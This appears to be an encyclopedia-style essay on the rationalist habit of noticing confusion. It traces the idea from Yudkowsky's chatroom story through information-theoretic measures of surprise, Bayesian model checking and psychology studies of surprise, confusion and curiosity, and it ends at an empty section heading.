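# Noticing confusion as a signal that one's model is wrong

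## The claim and where it came from

Noticing confusion is a habit of reasoning that writers in the rationalist community teach and try to practise. This loose community formed in the late 2000s around the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong. They claim that the feeling of confusion is evidence. When something feels forced or does not fit, a person may hold a false belief, have just heard a false report, or be asking a question that makes no sense as it stands.

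The usual starting point is a story in *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), a short post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped the rationalist community. Yudkowsky was in an online chatroom when a stranger asked for medical advice on behalf of a friend. The friend had felt sudden chest pains and called an ambulance, but the paramedics told him it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that New York paramedics had to take every caller to the emergency room because the ambulance company could otherwise face a ruinous lawsuit. But he also remembered several occasions when symptoms had alarmed him and a doctor had stayed calm, and the doctor had been right each time. So he answered that if the paramedics said it was nothing, it must be nothing. This explained the story, though it "still felt a little forced". Later the stranger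 said that his friend had made the whole thing up.

Yudkowsky blames himself for stretching his beliefs to explain an event that never happened. He used what he knew about calm doctors to explain why the paramedics had supposedly left the man behind, but he could also have used what he knew about lawsuits to explain why they took him away. Beliefs that can explain any outcome give no reason to expect one over another, so he measures a reasoner's strength by the "ability to be more confused by fiction than by reality". This idea can be stated precisely in probability theory. He thinks the faint sense that an explanation is strained should be as noticeable as a siren and a neon sign, because it means that either your model is false or the story is wrong.

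In the chatroom case the story was wrong, but in the comments under the post Yudkowsky described a case where his own model was wrong. A friend of his saw a strange blur and bright floating shapes, and then had a violent headache. Yudkowsky had studied some neurology and feared a stroke, but the advice line told her to see a doctor in the next day or two, and the emergency room nurse seemed unworried. Their calm did not fit his model. She was having a migraine, which he didn't recognize because he had read about strokes but had no idea what a migraine looked like.

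Other commenters pointed out that the report could be true but incomplete, a possibility the neon sign omits. The man might have refused to go to hospital, or the crew might have had to leave for a bad car crash. Neither would contradict the general picture of how ambulances work, since "nearly always" allows exceptions. One commenter saw nothing irrational in believing a stranger with no motive to lie, and another complained that people remember only the hunches that came true.

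The error can also be in a background assumption, as in a fable that Yudkowsky retells in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. A teacher shows her physics students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. They touch it and find the near side cool and the far side warm. Some propose air currents, others an odd pattern of metals in the plate, and nobody writes down that this seems impossible. The teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. The students' observation was accurate and ordinary physics still held, but they had falsely assumed, without thinking to say so, that the plate had been standing that way all along.

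### Model, surprise, confusion, curiosity, anomaly

A model here is a person's picture of how some part of the world works, which makes some observations likely and others unlikely. It can be very small. The *Rationality Checklist* of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning in workshops, gives the example of a traveller who believes her flight leaves on Thursday. On Tuesday she gets an email telling her to prepare for her flight "tomorrow". Her belief is a model of her week, and it made that email unlikely.

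Surprise is the immediate reaction to an event that violates an expectation. It can be over in a second, as when a friend jumps out from behind a door and you know at once what happened. Confusion is the feeling that things you believe or observe do not fit together and that you cannot yet say why. The traveller who notices the word "tomorrow" has two dates that cannot both be right, and she does not know which to reject until she checks her ticket.

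Confusion can also occur without surprise. *Explanations* (2018), a LessWrong post, uses the old puzzle of why mirrors swap left and right but not up and down. Mirrors don't startle anyone, but the puzzle is confusing because the belief that they swap left and right conflicts with the knowledge that they treat both directions alike. The post contrasts this with an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which someone asks why Aunt Minnie is in hospital and is told that she slipped on the ice and broke her hip. That answer gives the asker new information without requiring them to abandon a belief. Resolving the mirror puzzle requires giving up some intuitive belief, and until that happens, a longer explanation of how light bounces off glass will not help.

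Curiosity is the wish to find out, and it can accompany either ignorance or confusion. A person can be curious about Aunt Minnie without being confused, or be confused about mirrors and not care. Ignorance and confusion differ as evidence because a gap in one's knowledge is not a sign of error, but if two beliefs really contradict each other, at least one of them is false.

An anomaly is an observation that an accepted model did not predict and does not readily explain. In a 2013 CFAR post, a detective climbs through an open window on a rainy day and starts reading the papers on the desk beside it. When the rain picks up again, she shuts the window to protect them, then realizes that they should have been soaked hours ago unless someone had opened the window only recently. She steps aside just in time to avoid a blow from a club. Confusion is the detective's reaction to the anomaly, in this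 case the dry papers, which would be there even if she never thought about them.

### Confusion about questions

Yudkowsky's *Dissolving the Question*, from March 2008, applies the idea to philosophy. If a tree falls in a forest and nobody hears it, does it make a sound? Two people can answer differently because one means vibrations in the air and the other means something heard, though they agree about everything either of them would observe. The question can still feel open. Yudkowsky suggests, as a metaphor and not as neurobiology, that the mind uses a category such as "sound" as a shortcut, and that whether the category applies still seems unanswered after all the particulars are known.

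Confusion of this sort marks an ill-posed question, one that has no correct answer as asked. A companion essay, *Wrong Questions*, suggests spotting such questions by trying to imagine a concrete state of the world that would answer them. We will probably never know what Queen Elizabeth I thought when she woke on her fortieth birthday, but we can easily imagine possible answers, so this is ordinary ignorance. Yudkowsky cannot imagine a satisfactory answer to "Why does anything exist at all?" He infers that the fault lies in his own thinking, writing that confusion "exists in the map, not in the territory".

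*Righting a Wrong Question* proposes asking where the belief came from. "Why do I have free will?" may have no answer, but "Why do I think I have free will?" must have one, because the belief exists and something caused it. Tracing the causes can vindicate the belief, as when someone thinks he is wearing socks because light bounces off actual socks into his eyes. It can also explain the belief away, as with a mirage, where the full account of why someone sees a lake doesn't involve an actual lake.

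This version of the claim is harder to check, because nobody can settle the question of free will as the stranger in the chatroom settled the earlier matter by coming back. Yudkowsky wants people to be able to describe, step by step, how the mind produces the puzzling intuition, in terms that are not themselves confusing, and he treats any leftover dissatisfaction as a warning that the work is unfinished. The mirror example suggests that this warning can mislead. According to *Explanations*, a reader may understand and agree with a good account of mirrors but still feel confused for a while, because agreeing with an argument does not immediately change what is easy to imagine. Readers had even more trouble with consciousness. One commenter on the free-will essay tried asking "Why do I think I'm experiencing something?" and could find no answer except that they actually were.

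### Forerunners

The idea that inquiry starts from a feeling goes back at least to Aristotle, who says in the *Metaphysics* that people first began to philosophise out of wonder, and that someone who is puzzled "thinks himself ignorant". One of his examples is the diagonal of a square. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal, and this astonishes anyone who has not yet seen the reason. But nothing would surprise a geometer, who knows the reason, more than a diagonal that did share a unit with the side. Learning therefore changes what would surprise a person, and Yudkowsky's slogan depends on the same point.

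In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and he calls that struggle "inquiry". He draws two consequences that matter for any attempt to use confusion deliberately. Writing a proposition down as a question does not start an inquiry, because without a real and living doubt the discussion is idle. And the struggle stops as soon as a person reaches a firm belief, "whether the belief be false or true". If Peirce is right, relief shows only that the discomfort has ended. Yudkowsky came close to settling on a false belief in the chatroom, where the only remaining sign that his explanation was wrong was a slight feeling of strain, which he ignored.

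Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, discusses confusion in a short section of *The Society of Mind* titled "Confusion". He observes that people dislike feeling confused and think less of themselves for it, but that it is much better to realise one is confused than to be confused without knowing it. The realisation prompts a person to examine and repair their thinking. Minsky compares confusion to pain because both drive us to get out of a predicament, but pain reflects a disturbance from outside, while confusion reflects a failing state of one's own mind. Both do damage when they make someone give up too much, as when a person stuck on one problem abandons a whole occupation.

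All three writers treat the feeling as a sign of the thinker's own ignorance, doubt or bad method. Yudkowsky's post also treats it as a sign that what other people say may be false. That is a bolder use, because someone who doesn't know how ambulances work can be just as puzzled by a true story.

### Later usage

Rationalists now speak of a "tiny note of discord", the quiet sense that something is off when what one sees differs from what one would have expected. The skill is bringing that sense to full attention. CFAR put it first on its checklist of habits, along with a phrase to think at the right moment, "I notice that I am confused". The checklist's example is the flight email, a real case in which a LessWrong reader failed to notice anything odd. In the 2013 post with the detective, CFAR writes that it is easy to want this skill but hard to train "well-calibrated confusion", meaning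 confusion that occurs only when something is wrong, and reliably then.

The phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. In *The phrase "I Notice That I Am Confused"* (2024), the blogger Patrick Stevens complained that he kept seeing it used in ways that did not match his understanding. He associates it with a specific act, which is to pause and replay the last explanation he accepted, as a programmer would step through faulty code. Several things might prompt him to do this. He may feel his picture of the world bending to accommodate something. Part of his mind may still be busy for no obvious reason, perhaps even keeping him from looking at a flaw. Or an explanation may feel complete while a piece of data still bothers him.

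Stevens's sense is narrower than CFAR's because he starts from an explanation that already feels compelling, while any odd observation qualifies on CFAR's checklist. The chatroom story fits Stevens's sense better, since Yudkowsky already had an explanation when he felt the strain. In the flight email example, the traveller has not explained anything yet, which is closer to CFAR's sense.

People also apply the phrase to concepts and arguments. Someone who can talk fluently about lift and Newton's third law may try to explain why a plane goes up and find that the same words would explain equally well why it goes down. Nothing unexpected has happened in the world, but the person has discovered that their understanding was hollow. Someone else may read a persuasive case for a strange conclusion, find no flaw in it, and still hesitate. Their reluctance can itself count as an odd fact that needs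 explaining, so it need not be treated as a separate kind of confusion.

In all these uses, the feeling helps only if a series of steps is completed. A person has an expectation, something fails to match it, the mismatch produces a feeling, and the person notices the feeling. The person then diagnoses what is wrong and decides whether to pursue it. Any of these steps can fail. The LessWrong reader with the flight email did not get as far as noticing. Yudkowsky, by his own account, noticed the problem in the chatroom and then ignored it, so the story that made "noticing" famous is about a bad diagnosis. The students at the radiator may have felt nothing, or felt something and ignored it when they wrote their answers, which would look the same either way. A listener who knew nothing about ambulances would have had no expectation for the stranger's story to violate, however closely they attended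 to their feelings.

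## When an accurate model should be surprised

Two listeners can give the same story different probabilities if only one of them knows how ambulance crews work. Surprisal measures how surprising an event is under a model, and equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the event. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, so an event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 carries 2, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. Plus' *Information is surprise*, an article in an online mathematics magazine, explains that the logarithm makes the surprisals of two independent events add up. The simpler measure 1/p also grows as events get rarer, but it would multiply, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. Surprisal is 0 for an event with probability 1 and infinite for an event with probability 0, which is why *Modeling as surprise*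 (2022) warns against ever giving an event a probability of 0.

### The chatroom story in numbers

Surprisal alone does not tell a listener whether to doubt a story. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely the evidence would be if the story were false with how likely it would be if the story were true. The numbers that follow are invented. Before hearing about the paramedics, the listener gives a 10% chance that the stranger's story is false. If it is false, the odd detail (a crew left a man with chest pains at home) has a probability of 0.05, since people who make things up often get such details wrong. If the story is true, the detail has a probability of only 0.005, because crews nearly always take such patients in. Then:

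P(false | detail) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.005 / 0.0095 ≈ 53%

The detail is ten times as likely in a false story as in a true one, so it raises the odds that the story is false from 1:9 to 10:9. The detail carries 7.6 bits of surprise if the story is true and 4.3 bits if it is false, and only the 3.3-bit difference should affect what the listener believes.

A second listener has no idea what crews do and finds the detail equally likely whether the story is true or false. The chance of falsehood then stays at 10%, whether that shared probability is 0.05 or one in a million. In this sense, someone who explains every outcome equally well knows nothing. Yudkowsky in effect became this second listener when he remembered the calm doctors. The memory raised the probability he gave to the detail if the story were true, and as that probability approached 0.05, his grounds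 for suspicion disappeared.

Raising that figure isn't always a mistake. The commenters who offered innocent reasons for the crew to leave were in effect arguing that 0.005 is too low. If the right figure is 0.02, the chance that the story is false is 22%. Which figure is right depends on facts about ambulances, not on Bayes' rule. But the probabilities of everything a crew might do have to add up to 1, so anyone who raises the probability that the crew leaves has to lower the probability that it takes the patient in.

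### Is fiction more surprising than reality?

Yudkowsky's slogan asks for a person to be more confused by fiction than by reality. Suppose we read "confused" as "having a high surprisal" and compare averages. If events follow a distribution Q and a person's model is P, the person's average surprisal is the cross-entropy of the two:

H(Q,P) = −Σ q log p = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, is the average surprisal that remains even when the model is exactly right. D(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra average surprisal that comes from using P when the true distribution is Q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Improving the model reduces the divergence but not the entropy.

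Suppose a person knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Each head gives her 0.51 bits of surprisal and each tail 1.74, so a real run averages 0.88 bits a toss. If someone fakes a run by writing down heads every time, it averages only 0.51 bits a toss, so the fake surprises her less than a real run would, even though her model is perfect. In general, a run faked by drawing from a distribution F has an average surprisal of H(F) + D(F‖Q), where Q is her model. The second term grows as F departs from Q, but a simple fake has so little entropy, H(F), that the total can still be lower than the average for a real run.

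A person who wrongly believes the coin is fair has a surprisal of 1 bit per toss for every sequence, so real and faked runs surprise him equally. If he learns the true bias, his average surprisal falls by 0.12 bits per toss on real runs but by 0.49 on the all-heads fake, so this fake now surprises him less than real runs do on average.

Knowing something about how fakes look protects the expert. Suppose she gives a 1% chance that a run comes from a faker who always writes heads. Twenty heads have a probability of about 0.0008 if the tosses are real and 1 if they come from that faker, so her probability of a fake rises to about 93%. The slogan is sound when read as a comparison of this kind. If she has accurate models of both true and invented reports, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they assign to a report favours the correct explanation on average.

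She could also notice that the run is not surprising enough. A hundred real tosses carry about 88 bits of surprise in total, with a standard deviation of 5.6, but a hundred heads carry only 51, which is more than six standard deviations too low. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) lists one-sidedness among the faults of the usual measures of surprise. Someone who watches only for high surprise will miss a record that has too little.

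Stories can be too clean in the same way. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Many people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

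In the chatroom, "the crew left because a call came in about a bad crash" sounds more plausible than "the crew left". The crew would be quite likely to leave if there were a crash. But the longer story requires both a crash and a departure, so it cannot be more probable than the departure alone. A storyteller who adds such details can make a listener less confused while making the listener's belief less likely to be true.

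*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* defends people's judgments here. It argues that classical probability works with a fixed model, whereas people revise their model as they learn from what they hear. That may explain why the extra detail appeals to them, but it doesn't make the longer story more probable under any single set of beliefs.

### Improbable events that surprise nobody

An outcome can also have high surprisal without being surprising. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, give the example of the exact number of specks of dust on your desk. Nobody expects that number, but finding it out wouldn't surprise anyone.

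The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a correction in 1948 called the surprise index. It divides the probability a person should expect to see on average, which is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, by the probability of what actually happened. In a raffle with a million equal tickets, every winner has a one-in-a-million chance, so the average is also one in a million and the index is 1. If a coin lands on its edge once in a million tosses, the average is about a half, and the index for an edge landing is about 500,000.

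The index also works for counts. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for independent events that arrive at a steady average rate λ. In *A surprising result about surprise index*, Cook (2024) explains that its sum of squared probabilities is close to 1/(2√(πλ)) for large λ. If a switchboard averages 100 calls an hour, an hour with exactly 100 calls has a 4% probability, but its index is only 0.7. An hour with 140 calls has an index of about 1,000.

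Weaver's index can't distinguish between sequences of fair coin tosses, though, because every sequence of 20 tosses has the same probability and so an index of 1. Twenty heads in a row would still make most players suspicious. The philosopher Paul Horwich requires that a surprising event also be more probable on some alternative assumption that isn't itself extremely improbable, as Harker summarises in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012). A trick coin would explain twenty heads, but a typical mix of heads and tails has no such alternative explanation.

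Harker thinks this misses important features of surprise and prefers, in Baras and Na'aman's summary, to say that surprises are contrary to expectations. But Horwich's own chapter in *Probability and Evidence* (2016) includes a case that is hard to explain on any view that requires an active expectation. If the moon exploded, we would reasonably be startled, even though none of us had been thinking about whether it would.

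In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum apply a related idea to coincidences, which other psychologists often cite as evidence that people reason badly about chance. They argue that a coincidence is an event that supports an alternative to one's current theory, though not necessarily by enough to make one accept it. Suppose a person thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a coin always lands heads, and is otherwise sure it's fair. After five heads, the odds are still about 31 to 1 that the coin is fair, and the run looks like a mere coincidence. After ten heads, the odds are about even. The number of heads it takes to make a person suspect the coin therefore depends on how strongly they believed it was fair beforehand.

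Not everyone accepts that such runs are surprising. Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with 92 heads in a row, and Guildenstern eventually decides that none of the tosses should surprise him because each was as likely to land heads as tails. Martin Smith defends him in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*. If the coin is fair, Guildenstern is right about each toss taken alone. But the run is evidence about whether the coin is fair, and a person who gave a trick coin any reasonable chance beforehand should now be almost certain that the coin is a trick one.

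Baras and Na'aman argue that a fact merits surprise when it is both unexpected and significant to the person, whether personally, morally or aesthetically. They reject the shared assumption that surprise depends only on probabilities and beliefs. On their account, an old friend's unexpected visit merits more surprise than a stranger's, even if both were equally unlikely. If they are right, surprise can be appropriate without suggesting that one's model is wrong.

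### Bayesian surprise

Another way to deal with the dust on the desk is to measure how far an observation moves a person's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as the divergence between a person's probabilities for the hypotheses after and before the observation, D(after‖before). Their unit, the "wow", corresponds to a doubling of a hypothesis's probability. An observation that is about equally improbable under every hypothesis barely changes beliefs, so it carries little Bayesian surprise.

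The informed listener in the chatroom raised the probability that the story was false from 10% to 53%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.82 bits. The detail had an overall probability of 0.0095 for that listener, or 6.7 bits of surprisal. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* divides surprisal into Bayesian surprise and the average surprisal that remains after a person has updated, here 5.9 bits. Neither hypothesis accounts for this remaining improbability. A listener who gives the detail a probability of 0.005 whether or not the story is true has 7.6 bits of surprisal, all of it remainder, and a Bayesian surprise of zero.

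Itti and Baldi tested their measure of surprise on eye movements. Eight people watched clips from a set of 50, showing street scenes, video games and television, while the researchers recorded 10,192 jumps in their gaze. The researchers computed surprise at each point of the screen from simple features such as colour and motion, and found that 72% of the jumps landed on places more surprising than average. Where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot, the figure was 84%. The measure predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best, which detected outliers. A blinking light or a shower of random pixels remains an outlier but soon stops being surprising. The experiment dealt with patches of an image and did not model what viewers believed about the scene, so it gives only indirect support to claims about stories or theories.

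Divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) measures it from the earlier beliefs to the later ones, which would give the chatroom listener 0.59 bits. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) describes another measure, Bayes factor surprise, which behaves like the difference between surprisal under a person's current beliefs and surprisal under the beliefs they started with. That difference is large when the current beliefs predict an observation worse than the original ones, as can happen when the world has suddenly changed. *Mutual Information Surprise* criticizes Bayesian surprise for shrinking as evidence accumulates, because settled beliefs hardly move. Every version depends on which hypotheses a person has thought of.

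### Why a good forecaster must sometimes be wrong

If noticing surprises is useful, it may seem that a reasoner should hope for as few as possible. Probability theory puts a limit on that hope. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky gives this name to the rule that the average of the probabilities a person might hold after an observation must equal the probability they hold now:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

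For the informed listener, H is the claim that the story is false and E is the odd detail. The listener had a 0.95% chance of hearing the detail, which would raise the probability of H from 10% to 53%, and a 99.05% chance of not hearing it, which would lower the probability to 9.6%. The large but unlikely rise exactly balances the small but likely fall. Statisticians call this principle the law of iterated expectations.

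A reasoner can look for evidence that tests a belief but cannot, on average, expect the evidence to strengthen it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and they took a good life as proof too, since witches try to appear virtuous. Anyone who saw a single trial would hear only half of this reasoning. But a wicked life and a good life can't both raise the probability of guilt, because then the accusers should have raised it before asking how the woman had lived.

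Someone who is very sure of a theory should expect many small confirmations and an occasional large surprise. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 90% chance happen nine times in ten. Over 100 independent forecasts at 90%, she should be wrong about ten times, with 3.3 bits of surprisal each time. The chance that she is never wrong is about 1 in 38,000, so if that happens, she has probably been understating what she knows. A single failure is no reason to think her model is wrong, but 25 failures in the hundred would be.

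She can't improve her record by pretending to be surer than she is. *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* discusses a lamp that flashes blue 30% of the time, green 20% and red 50%, and asks for a scoring rule under which honest probabilities earn the best average score. Surprisal is such a rule, because the term D(Q‖P) is zero only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Honest forecasts average 1.49 bits of surprisal per flash. Someone who claims 80% for red and 10% for each of the other colors is less surprised by the red flashes, but so much more surprised by the others that the average rises to 1.82 bits.

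### When every hypothesis is wrong

All of this assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose a person believes that a coin's tosses are independent and that it lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and thinks the two rates equally likely. The coin then alternates between heads and tails for 20 tosses. This sequence has the same probability under both hypotheses, 0.4¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰, or about 6 in 10 million. The odds between them therefore stay even, and the Bayesian surprise is zero, even though the coin is plainly abnormal.

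Surprisal does no better here. The sequence carries 20.6 bits, and on either hypothesis 20 tosses carry 19.4 on average, so the total is ordinary. Comparing the total with its expected value often does reveal a bad model. Arbital's *Strictly confused* uses a coin that supposedly lands heads 90% of the time. If 100 tosses come out half heads and half tails, a person who expected about 47 bits of surprisal gets about 174. She can tell that something is wrong without having thought of a fair coin. Arbital calls this being "strictly confused", and it is perhaps the closest formal match to noticing confusion before one has an explanation. But the comparison misses the alternating tosses, because it catches only data that are unusually improbable under the model.

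Counting alternations shows that both hypotheses fail. Twenty tosses make 19 neighbouring pairs, and under either hypothesis the two tosses in a pair differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so about nine pairs should differ. All 19 do, which has a probability of about 1 in 790,000 under either hypothesis.

A person could find something odd in any sequence of coin tosses by choosing what to count afterwards. Arbital gives a comic example in which a critic points out that some tosses begin with a palindrome of four followed by a palindrome of five, which a fair coin produces only one time in 16. Naming the pattern in advance would avoid this problem, and so would choosing a pattern so simple that few others are as simple. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues reject the view that surprise is a matter of improbability. They make order central to surprise and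 base their account on algorithmic information theory, which measures how short a description of some data can be. The single word "alternating" can describe 20 tosses, whereas the critic's palindromes leave most of the sequence undescribed.

Statisticians call this kind of test model checking. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Gelman and Shalizi argue that updating cannot replace it. They follow the statistician George Box, who had stressed its importance for Bayesians decades earlier. Someone who only updates can never come to believe a hypothesis they gave zero probability at the start. If every hypothesis they consider is false, probability tends to concentrate on those closest to the truth, as measured by divergence, and these may still be badly wrong. If two are equally close, belief can swing between them forever. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis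 doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what probability it should assign to the data, and the choice can greatly change the result.

They recommend a posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many new datasets of the same size, and compares them with the real one, either by eye or by a number such as the count of alternations. If the simulations hardly ever resemble the data in that respect, the model has failed, and the statistician can know this without having an alternative.

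Gelman and Shalizi give an example of this from a study of American voters. The first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting everywhere. When the researchers plotted survey answers against the fitted curves, the two did not match. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they tried to separate ethnic groups after the 2008 election, the improved model failed too. The graphs were useful because they showed where each model failed, and so what to change.

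Gelman and Shalizi concede that with enough data almost any model in social science will fail some check, since all of them are simplifications. They therefore look for errors that would undermine their conclusions. A person who notices confusion also has to decide whether the error matters for their conclusions, because everyday models are wrong in many ways that don't.

Passing a check can be very weak evidence for a model. Mayo (2014), a philosopher of statistics, counts a good fit as evidence for a hypothesis only if the fit would be improbable were the hypothesis false. Both hypotheses about the alternating coin would have passed a check on the number of heads, since each gives ten heads in 20 tosses a probability of about 12%. But a strictly alternating coin always gives ten heads in 20 tosses, so passing this check is no evidence that the tosses were independent.

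## Surprise, confusion and curiosity as feelings

A statistician can compute a surprisal or run a model check, but most people depend on a feeling to notice when a model has failed. Psychologists call surprise, confusion and curiosity "epistemic emotions", meaning emotions about knowledge rather than danger or success. They have studied these emotions mostly in students, and broadly agree on the order in which the three occur.

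### From a failed expectation to a feeling

A person first tries to fit new information into what they already know. In *Confusion*, a handbook chapter, D'Mello and Graesser (2014) follow the psychologist George Mandler, who held that when something doesn't fit, attention shifts to it and the body becomes aroused. The emotion that comes next depends on the circumstances, and if the event is very unexpected, that emotion is surprise. Rainer Reisenzein and his colleagues describe surprise as the reaction to a clash between an event and a schema, an organised set of expectations such as what normally happens in a restaurant. The clash interrupts whatever the person was thinking about.

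The feeling that follows surprise seems to depend on whether the person expects to make sense of the event. The psychologist Paul Silvia proposed that novelty leads to interest when people think they can understand it and to confusion when they think they can't. He tested this with unfamiliar poems, which interested readers who had the background to understand them and confused readers who didn't.

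George Loewenstein explains curiosity as the awareness of an information gap, the difference between what one knows and what one wants to know. The feeling is partly pleasure and partly impatience for the answer. Confusion is harder to act on than curiosity because a curious person can usually say what would fill the gap, such as the name of a poet, while a confused person often can't.

D'Mello and Graesser treat confusion as the feeling of being at an impasse. In one of their experiments, people read illustrated texts about how devices such as doorbells and toasters work, then had to diagnose a fault, such as a doorbell that gave one short ding and went silent. They reported more confusion when they had to diagnose a fault than when they only had to read about a working device.

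The two psychologists suggest that a mismatch has to reach a certain size before a person feels confused, and that a much larger one leaves the person bewildered. In their account, the confusion soon fades if the person turns to other things. A person who keeps working on the problem may resolve it and become absorbed in the task again, or may fail, become frustrated, and eventually get bored and give up. Consistent with this account, students working with AutoTutor, a computer tutor that holds conversations, moved back and forth between absorption and confusion, between confusion and frustration, and between frustration and boredom. But nobody has measured the thresholds, so the account remains tentative. If it is right, people will miss some real mismatches because they are too small to feel.

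Researchers define "confusion" in different ways. *The Confrustion Constellation* acknowledges the inconsistency but finds a mismatch of information in every definition. *Puzzle-Solving Activity as an Indicator of Epistemic Confusion* cites a looser definition, "a noticeable lack of understanding and being unsure how to proceed". That would include Silvia's poetry readers, who lacked background knowledge but did not necessarily believe anything false. A student who ticks "confused" on a questionnaire may therefore be reporting only a lack of knowledge. Few of the experiments separate this from the narrower feeling that the rationalist claim depends on.

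### Errors made with confidence

The most direct evidence on what triggers the three feelings comes from Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues (2019), in *Surprise, Curiosity, and Confusion Promote Knowledge Exploration*. They gave people 20 trivia statements to judge true or false. Some exploited widespread misconceptions, such as "Ketchup is an American invention", and others were less likely to produce confident mistakes. After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and immediately learned whether they were right. They then rated how surprised, curious, confused, ashamed and proud they felt, from 1 to 5. Finally, they could ask for an explanation and then for up to two more pieces of information on the topic. The researchers ran the study online with 169 people and in a laboratory with 79, then combined the results with those of their earlier study with the same design.

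All three feelings were strongest after errors people had made with high confidence. The table gives standardised coefficients for wrong answers. A coefficient of 0.65 means that when a person's confidence was one standard deviation higher, their surprise at being wrong was 0.65 standard deviations higher. The analysis compares answers from the same person, so differences in how easily people are surprised do not affect the coefficients.

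| Feeling after a wrong answer | Online | Laboratory | All three studies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.649 | 0.596 | 0.651 |
| Confusion | 0.499 | 0.436 | 0.508 |
| Curiosity | 0.345 | 0.315 | 0.365 |

The relation reversed after right answers. The more confident people had been, the less surprise (−0.514 in the combined data), curiosity (−0.409) and confusion (−0.185) they felt.

Surprisal also rises with confidence after a wrong answer and falls as confidence rises after a right one. Pride and shame, by contrast, depended mainly on whether the answer was right, and much less on the combination of confidence and error. So surprise, confusion and curiosity are not just the unpleasantness of failing.

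In the online study, curiosity averaged 3.28 after wrong answers and 2.30 after right ones. Confusion was milder, averaging 2.04 after wrong answers, and was almost absent after right ones, at 1.16. By the standard of the chatroom calculation, curiosity is a poor sign of error because people are also curious about things they got right. Confusion looks like a better sign, although these participants already knew which of their answers were wrong.

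Confusion predicted whether people would seek explanations much less strongly than curiosity did. After wrong answers, the combined coefficient linking curiosity to requests for information was 0.330, compared with 0.079 for confusion. The link with confusion had been statistically significant in the earlier study but was not in either new one. It was 0.062 online (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.127) and 0.083 in the laboratory (−0.029 to 0.195). The intervals overlap heavily, so there is most likely a small positive effect that single studies of this size can easily miss. Participants only had to click "yes" to get an explanation, so confusion may not lead people to seek one when finding it takes real work.

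Vogl and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. They assumed that surprise comes first and leads to confusion and curiosity. The data fit that assumption, but participants rated all the feelings at the same time.

### Without feedback

In the trivia studies, people felt confused because someone had just told them they were wrong. The stranger in the chatroom didn't tell Yudkowsky he was wrong until later. For noticing confusion, the more important question is therefore whether these feelings arise when nobody points out the error. A larger study nearly answers it.

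Nerantzaki, Stergiadou and Metallidou (2025), in *Affective Reactions When Learning That Our Answer Is Biased*, gave 596 students at Greek universities two problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. One was the Linda problem, and the other described a doctor's trial of a new drug and asked what the numbers of treated and untreated patients showed. About 40% answered the first correctly and about 47% the second. The researchers then gave the students the correct answer without explaining it and asked them to rate their surprise, confusion and curiosity from 1 to 4. They asked again after explaining the answer in detail.

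Students who had answered wrongly reported more surprise, confusion and curiosity. After the explanation, their confusion fell more than their surprise or curiosity. In the drug problem, their average confusion fell from 2.59 to 1.63, while surprise fell from 2.47 to 2.09 and curiosity from 2.66 to 2.03. We would expect this if confusion is the feeling of not yet being able to make something fit. But every group that rated its feelings twice got an explanation in between, so some of the drop may just be the feelings fading.

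The study didn't measure how confused the students were before they heard the answer, so it can't show whether the feelings arise without negative feedback. Before any feedback, students who were wrong rated themselves about as confident as those who were right, which suggests that they had little warning of their mistake. But confidence is a crude measure, because a person can feel a faint strain and still tick "very much". Other experiments, which bear on how accurate the feeling is, look for fainter signs of conflict.

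These studies also differ from the flight email example in how people learned of the mismatch. Participants in both studies committed to an answer and were then explicitly contradicted, whereas the traveller had to notice the mismatch unprompted.

### Planted contradictions

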